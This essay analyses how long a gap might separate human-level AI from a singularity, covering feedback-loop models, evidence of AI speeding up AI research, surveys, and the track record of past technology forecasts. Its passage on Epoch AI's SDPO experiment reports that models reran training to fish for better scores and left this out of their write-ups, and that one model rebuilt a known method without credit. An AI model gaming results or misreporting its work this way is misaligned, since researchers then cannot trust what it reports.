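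AI Impacts also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on somebody's view of what is coming. The stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people, it says, are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The organizers treat the forecasts as rough estimates that should prompt closer study, and don't claim that they are very reliable. They acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

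Averaging many answers helps when people make different mistakes. If one respondent's date is too early and another's is too late, the errors partly cancel, and averages of noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields. An error that most respondents share doesn't cancel, however many of them reply. Such an error would arise if a question pushed everyone toward later dates, or if AI researchers generally underestimated how fast their field moves.

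## How long would the interval from human-level AI to a singularity be?

The main survey dates are only for human-level AI. Estimates of the interval from there to a singularity range from less than a year to more than thirty years. Most of the difference comes from the unsettled question of whether progress would keep getting faster if AI did the research that improves AI, or whether the difficulty of finding improvements would grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

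The length of the interval also depends on which event counts as the singularity. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside data centers, while Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would also require medical advances and regulatory approval. For example, the same AI could set off an intelligence explosion in 2032 and contribute to a merger in 2060.

### The case for a short interval

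A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and nobody can copy one. A company that trained an AI as good as its best researchers could run copies on every suitable chip it owned. Suppose the company employs 1,000 researchers and can run 100,000 copies of the AI, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one day, the copies would do as much work as the human staff does in 1,000 days. Any improvement they made to the AI's software would let the same chips run more copies, or better ones.

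Tom Davidson, who devised the elapsed-time method for estimating when AGI will arrive, has developed this argument with colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip designs, and in the third, it also builds the factories and power plants. The software loop could start soonest and run fastest because it needs no new equipment.

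### A model with one unknown number

The speed of the software loop depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let S be the performance of AI software on fixed hardware and R the total research effort that people and machines have put in so far. If every doubling of R produces r doublings of S, then

S is proportional to R^r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the effort put in each month is proportional to S. When the software doubles, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

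length of each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the one before.

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, done at twice the pace, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time, so the software improves at a steady exponential rate.

The table shows how long ten doublings take, which together make the software about a thousand times better. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes three months. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, which is a doubling every seven and a half months, so AI researchers would have to start out two and a half times as fast.

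| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 | 256 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 18,000 | about 4,500 years |

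The very long times in the bottom rows follow from the assumption that only software improves. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, so AI would keep progressing at a pace set largely by hardware and spending. A low r means that the software loop adds little to that pace.

The model breaks down differently at the top of the table, where r is 2. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into 3.4 times the length of the first, so software performance would become infinite in just over ten months. Real software must reach some limit, so r has to fall eventually, but the model can't show whether that happens after five doublings or fifty.

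On the assumptions in the last column, the interval would last between five and twenty years only if r were in a narrow band, from about 0.66 to 0.84. Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap corresponds to an r of 0.68. If r were 1.2, the same ten doublings would take less than two years. A forecaster who expects a gap of about sixteen years therefore needs either a fairly precise estimate of r or a reason for delay unrelated to r.

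### How well anyone knows r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the effort that went into them. Epoch AI, a research group, found values of about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for a chess engine. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither comes from the kind of system that would run the loop.

The hardest part of estimating r is measuring effort. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is 1.6 doublings a year. If researchers' working time grows by 50 percent a year and the computation used for experiments grows 3.6-fold, counting only working time gives an r of 2.7, and counting only computation gives 0.86. The same record of software progress therefore supports either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on which input mattered.

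In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the point when AI can fully automate AI research, with a central value of 1.2. If r is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58 percent. An r of 3.6 gives an interval of eight months, and an r of 0.4 gives about 4,500 years, as shown in the top and bottom rows of the table.

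Davidson and Houlden's forecast also depends on their estimates of how much faster research would go at the start and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Three years of progress at the recent pace, counting hardware as well as algorithms, is roughly the ten doublings in the table. A simpler model of Davidson's, which Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026, reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is the question behind the disagreement over r.

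### What could slow the loop

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. A hundred thousand copies with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for results. If labor and experimental computation matter equally, doubling the labor alone raises research output by only 41 percent. The value of r at which the loop starts to accelerate then rises from 1 to 2. With r at 1.2, ten doublings would take almost nine years instead of nineteen months. Davidson and Houlden allowed for some of this effect when they chose their range, so applying the full correction to their results would count part of it twice.

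Whether extra thinking can replace experiments is an open empirical question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labor and computation could substitute for each other, which favors an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounted for frontier experiments growing with the size of the best models, the two were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Defenders of a short interval reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. That is plausible, but the record of human researchers doesn't show how much this would help.

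Training also takes time, so a more efficient training method doesn't help the AI researchers until someone has trained a new model with it. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, the seventh would take only eleven days, while large training runs have usually taken months. If no doubling could take less than a month, the ten doublings would take nearly fourteen months instead of ten. Davidson answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their training runs. Retraining therefore makes a short interval longer, but it remains fairly short.

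Physical production could add years. If software alone can't sustain the loop, AI has to help design better chips, build factories and expand the power supply. A chip factory takes years to build, and the machines inside it come from a few specialized suppliers. Robots might shorten the work, but they would have to be manufactured first. Once under way, however, a loop that includes factories could run much longer than one that depends on software alone, because the supply of chips would also grow.

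Slow institutional change is the main reason to expect a long interval before AI changes ordinary life. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. The researchers also ask whether computer simulations or different rules could speed up drug testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, placed AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal".

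Their argument bears directly on Kurzweil's merger, since brain implants would have to go through clinical trials. It has less force against an intelligence explosion inside a company that needs no outside approval to use its own AI in its research. In that case, the relevant institutions would be governments that decided to slow the work down. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt a rapid explosion for a separate reason, that AI has improved quickly at tasks with easily checked answers but much less at open-ended ones. AI research involves a lot of open-ended work.

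### The curve that reached infinity on November 13, 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. With N as the number of people and t as the year, it was

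N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. They put the standard error of the date at five and a half years. That date passed three weeks ago, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The curve is a hyperbola, the same kind that the software model produces when r is above 1. On an exponential curve the population doubles at regular intervals, but on this hyperbola each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the final date, so the doublings get faster as the population grows.

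It fitted the past because a loop of this kind operated for most of history. More people produced more inventions, such as better tools and crops, which let the land feed more people. Families used most of the extra food to raise more children, so the growth rate rose along with the population. The economist Michael Kremer later modeled this loop formally and found that the model matched the long historical record well.

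The table compares the curve with the approximate real figures.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

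The curve failed because the link between prosperity and births changed. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then declined. As incomes, schooling and access to contraception increased, people chose to have fewer children, and economic growth raised living standards instead of supporting larger families. Invention continued, and the world didn't run out of food. Nothing in the population figures before 1960 suggested that this part of the loop would change.

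In 1990, thirty years after publication, the curve was still within 6 percent of the real population. But the growth rate had stayed flat since 1975, when the curve implied that it should have risen by about half. Someone who checked only the total would have missed this and thought the forecast was doing very well. Likewise, the rate of AI progress, and whether that rate is still rising, are better evidence of an intelligence explosion than the level AI has reached.

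A change of method in AI can easily look like hyperbolic growth. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the measures. The best predictions for those three came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On that account, the acceleration came from switching to a better technique, which gives no reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

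### Has the loop started?

The most direct evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small team from METR worked there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the AI Futures Project used this conclusion to revise its forecasts. The conclusion drew on scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

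That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and on many of the tests they are close to the maximum, which makes further progress hard to measure.

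*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training computation. This makes a feedback loop more likely, but outsiders can't check the reasoning that connects the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration therefore rests largely on the team's judgment.

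A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of human researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's figure.
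2. New algorithms come from researchers' labor and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't accelerated, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, and calls the figure very uncertain.

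Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

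The third step in Cotra's reasoning shows why one measured doubling can't settle the value of r. When AI first takes over a large part of the research, progress speeds up whether r is high or low. Later, the gain fades as the remaining problems get harder, unless some other input makes up for it or r is high enough for the pace to keep rising even after AI has taken over all the work. METR's data cover the first year of a partial takeover, but Cotra's estimate that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding.

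There is some evidence that it could. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) The evidence has also strengthened quite quickly. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, still judged that the gain in researchers' productivity was real but probably too small to speed up progress much.

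AI has done much less well in tests of whether it can do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to have models rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access.

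Neither model came close to SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, apparently by adapting methods it already had. That figure fell to 15 percent after the researchers corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains from outside the permitted task. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both knew that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' final write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, so a human researcher would have had to check everything.

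Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. They tested only one invention, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

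*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point from two case studies. It argues that most tests of research ability use narrow tasks with easily verified results, while real research is much broader. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the studies, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers.

METR's result and Epoch AI's are compatible. AI can double a company's pace by writing code, running experiments and analyzing data while people choose the direction and catch the mistakes. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny. The simple model describes an interval in which AI does all the research. People were still doing essential parts of the research at Anthropic in October 2026, so that interval had not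 begun.

More detailed measurements would help show how close AI is to automating its own development. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If ratings rose everywhere except in a few tasks, the loop of AI improving AI would be likely to stall at those tasks.

### What survey respondents expect

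Some surveys have asked about the interval directly. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how long after human-level AI it would take for machines to greatly surpass every human in most professions. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed. The table gives the median answers.

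| Respondents | Chance within two years | Chance within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

Most respondents thought an interval of under two years was possible but unlikely, and gave a substantial chance to one of more than thirty years. They disagreed with Davidson and Houlden, who thought it more likely than not that at least three years of progress would happen in a single year. The questions aren't quite the same, since a machine could become a thousand times more efficient and still not be vastly better than people at every profession. All these answers came before AI was doing much research, so we can't infer much from them about how researchers would interpret METR's findings.

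In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller survey on the feedback loop, with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

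When both groups assumed that AI would outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, their medians were close, at 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. They still disagreed widely about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't resolve the disagreement. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention, much as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do. With eighteen participants the exact figures mean little, but they show that people can agree about the speed of AI research and still expect very different intervals before AI transforms the world.

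### Combining the arrival date with the interval

The following calculation is an independent one. It starts from the LEAP panel's arrival dates, which imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. A straight line between the panel's dates puts the chance by 2045 at

0.8 × (25% + 6/11 × 25%) = about 31 percent.

| Interval after AGI | AGI must arrive by | Highest possible chance of a singularity by 2045 |
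|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 31% |
| Six years | 2039 | 20% |
| Sixteen years | 2029 | Less than 20% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits because AGI might arrive without a singularity ever following. If the chance that a singularity follows is 70 percent, the 31 percent figure falls to about 22 percent. So someone who accepts LEAP's dates can't consistently think a singularity by 2045 is more likely than not, however short the interval.

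Disagreement about the arrival date can matter as much as disagreement about the interval. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, their expert-level threshold, arrives before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If it does, even a sixteen-year interval would end before 2044. On their figures, the chance of a singularity by 2045 could be 65 percent or higher, if one follows TED-AI.

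The two uncertainties may also be connected, so the forecasts for each stage do not by themselves determine the chance of a singularity by 2045. Suppose the interval is equally likely to be negligible or twenty years, and keep the 31 percent chance of AGI by 2045. With a twenty-year interval, AGI would have had to arrive by 2025, so a singularity by 2045 now requires a negligible interval. If the interval is unrelated to the arrival date, the chance of a singularity by 2045 is half of 31 percent, or about 15 percent. If every arrival by 2045 comes with a negligible interval, the chance is the full 31 percent. If every arrival by 2045 comes with a twenty-year interval, the chance is zero.

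If human-level AI arrives early, there is good reason to expect a short interval to a singularity. AI already helps to build its successors, and the feedback that brings human-level AI sooner would also speed up what follows. A forecaster who underestimates how well AI can do research will probably put human-level AI too late and also make the interval too long, and the two errors add up in the date for a singularity. The same happens in the other direction when a forecaster overestimates how well AI can do research.

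Other effects, by contrast, link a later arrival to a shorter interval. If human-level AI comes later, the world will have more chips and can run more copies from the first day. An early arrival that used up most of the available computation would leave less for experiments. A frightening early success could also lead governments to restrict further research. An easier definition of human-level AI also gives an earlier date and leaves more work for the interval. For example, an interval that starts at Legg's minimal AGI includes the three to six years he expects before full AGI.

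## How accurate were technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Nobody can check current forecasts of human-level AI until the predicted dates arrive, but many older forecasts about other technologies can already be checked. Researchers and bloggers who checked them report hit rates from 3 percent to 76 percent. Part of that range comes from differences between the forecasters, and much of the rest comes from the scoring rules. Some scorers counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the named year, while others counted any predicted technology that existed by then.

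### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that hadn't happened yet but still might, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were.

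The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defense, and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but in all other fields fewer than about half were.

Kahn and Wiener apparently expected to do far better. They wrote that, for each innovation, some responsible person would argue that it was very likely before 2000, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Luke Muehlhauser was studying long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), he concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

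He admits that the sentence could be read more mildly, to mean that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent, of arriving in time. But right after the list of a hundred, Kahn and Wiener printed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they would bet on at even money, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the shorter one, they must have given each of the hundred more than 83 percent.

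The Brier score shows how much the choice of reading matters. If they gave every innovation 90 percent and 45 of the hundred arrived, their score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45.

A person who said 50 percent every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Reading each forecast as 65 percent, the bottom of the milder range, gives Kahn and Wiener a score of 0.29. They were overconfident on either reading, but much less so on the milder one.

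They wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but their list still seems to be a forecast, since people who offer betting odds on an event are forecasting it. Muehlhauser thinks the disclaimer covers the broad scenarios that fill most of the book and not the list, which reads like a set of predictions.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what everyday life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later decades. Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine volunteers gave 42 percent of their ratings as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, recruited through another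 website, the figures were 30 and 57 percent respectively.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. The volunteers' ratings were 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. They were unanimous on only five statements, which they all rated false. All five were about virtual reality, which Kurzweil had expected to be so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person. The statement with the best average rating was that a human underclass would still exist. The second best was a less obvious prediction, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

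Kurzweil rates himself much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives his own tally of 108 predictions for 2009: 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. The first two groups together make up 94 percent. A wider tally of 147 predictions has 115 correct and 12 essentially correct, which gives the 86 percent that his admirers often quote.

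| Who scored Kurzweil | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 since the 1990s | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 2020 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Dan Luu, a blogger | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% |

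Some of the gap comes from how late predictions were counted. Kurzweil labeled a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years of the deadline. Anyone who checks whether it had come true by 2009 has to count it as a miss.

Kurzweil also reads his own words generously. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and in 2010 he insisted that they were. IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey projecting that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. He defended a prediction that people would commonly use translation software on the phone by pointing to apps released at the end of 2009. He also replied that he had never said displays built into eyeglasses would be common. The magazine objects that he complains when critics read him too literally but relies on his exact wording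 himself.

Scores also depend on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second part true. The passage is half right if counted as two predictions but wrong if counted as one, because it took no foresight to say that ordinary roads would survive. Dividing can also lower a score. If four statements depend on one technology that never arrives, a scorer who separates them records four misses where Kurzweil might record one.

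Even so, the volunteers' scores for 2009 are respectable, because most of the statements were specific enough that a random guess would nearly always have been wrong. The drop from 42 to 24 percent as the horizon doubled suggests that longer forecasts are less accurate, but this is only rough evidence, because the statements and most of the raters had also changed.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

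Collections of old predictions usually have a selection bias, because people remember forecasters who got something right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing people who were famous for something other than forecasting. He commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction.

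Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every technology prediction it could find. Scorers marked each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to base it on). The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The last column is an independent calculation.

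| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the difficult predictions (rated 4 or 5), again leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

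Leech, one of Arb's researchers, says scorers can be biased against old forecasts. He often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realized it had come true under another name. A hurried scorer might have marked such a claim wrong.

Scoring also depends on how strict the judge is. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore an Asimov newspaper article using Arb's three categories. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions both had identified, and was generally harsher on the others. Ten predictions are too few to show which scores were right, but disagreement on three of them suggests that differences of a few percentage points between forecasters' scores mean little.

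### Is that record "fine"?

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judges Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He calls their combined record mediocre but far from clueless, especially since they were mostly making casual guesses. He sees the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener, and thinks their 45 percent accuracy looks foolish only because they sounded so sure. He concludes that past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

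Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can foresee such things, which led him to ask how accurate past forecasts were. He says people should take careful AI forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's guesses, with about an even chance of being right on hard questions.

Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. Kurzweil got 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent for the part of a 1997 book that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10 percent for a 1998 book. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu then criticized Karnofsky's figures, and most of the dispute comes from four scoring choices.

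**Near misses.** Karnofsky leaves out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. Luu leaves out ambiguous ones but counts near misses as wrong. Arb's data don't separate ambiguous predictions from near misses, but the last column of the table shows the worst case, in which both count as wrong. That lowers Asimov's accuracy by nine percentage points, Clarke's by seven and Heinlein's by four, so the treatment of near misses can explain only a small part of the gap between Karnofsky's and Luu's verdicts.

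Arb gave full credit to some statements that Luu would have thrown out. For example, Asimov wrote that society "may well" use the computer's power to foster creativity, a claim that can't turn out false. Arb also credited statements that an existing trend, such as worry about pollution, would grow. Arb noted that most of the predictions were vague. Removing the vague ones would probably lower the hit rates, but nobody has published the recalculated rates.

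**How to combine ratings.** Karnofsky pools all the ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and finds almost three times as many "false" or "weakly false" ratings as "true" or "weakly true" ones. Luu objects that this measures shares of ratings, while a forecaster's accuracy is the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averages the ratings for each of the 105 statements, only 3 round to "true". But a few raters who understood a statement differently can pull its average down. The median rating is "true" for 6 statements, and the most common rating is "true" for 14. Depending on the method, the hit rate is therefore 3, 6 or 13 percent, not counting statements rated "weakly true".

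Karnofsky gives Kurzweil some credit for making bold predictions. Luu replies that boldness should count only if the bold predictions came true, and Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's record, but it doesn't apply to Asimov and Clarke, who did at least as well on their difficult predictions as on the rest.

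The two men also scored different people. Luu's list includes professional futurists who promised revolutions within ten or twenty years, while Clarke often predicted that progress would be less exciting than people hoped. Some of the gap between 7 percent and 47 percent therefore probably reflects a real difference in the forecasters' accuracy.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about today's AI forecasts. Karnofsky expects them to be better than Asimov's guesses because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability at the end of a calculation adds nothing if the most important input was a guess, as with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

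Luu found better records outside the list. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s on how the internet would develop, though they gave no dates. He attributes the accuracy of both to deep knowledge of the subject. But he picked these examples from memory, partly because they had turned out well, so they can't show how often such experts succeed.

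Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasts contain any information, and the record supports his answer that they do. A reader deciding whether to believe the 2045 date needs a stricter test, closer to Luu's, because the claim is about the year itself.

### Larger collections

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested the timing of a much broader collection of forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the named year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2010 had a horizon of twenty years, so the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016. By the same rule, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would succeed if the singularity happened between 2033 and 2057.

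About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of those eleven or more years ahead did, even though the rule allows more years of error as the horizon grows. The 14 percent figure is weak evidence about forecasts as long as Kurzweil's, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons of more than twenty years as outliers.

They tested nine features of each forecast, and only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate than those from qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces the work to a 2012 report that co-author Carie Mullins prepared for the US Defense Department. According to this account, extending measured trends predicted timing better than asking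 for opinions. That favors Kurzweil's reliance on price trends, and the newer models that extend AI's measured progress, over surveys. However, this advantage applies only to the part of a forecast that a measured trend covers, and no measured trend covers every step needed to date the singularity.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy. It assessed 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, with partial credit allowed, and the average score was 0.76.

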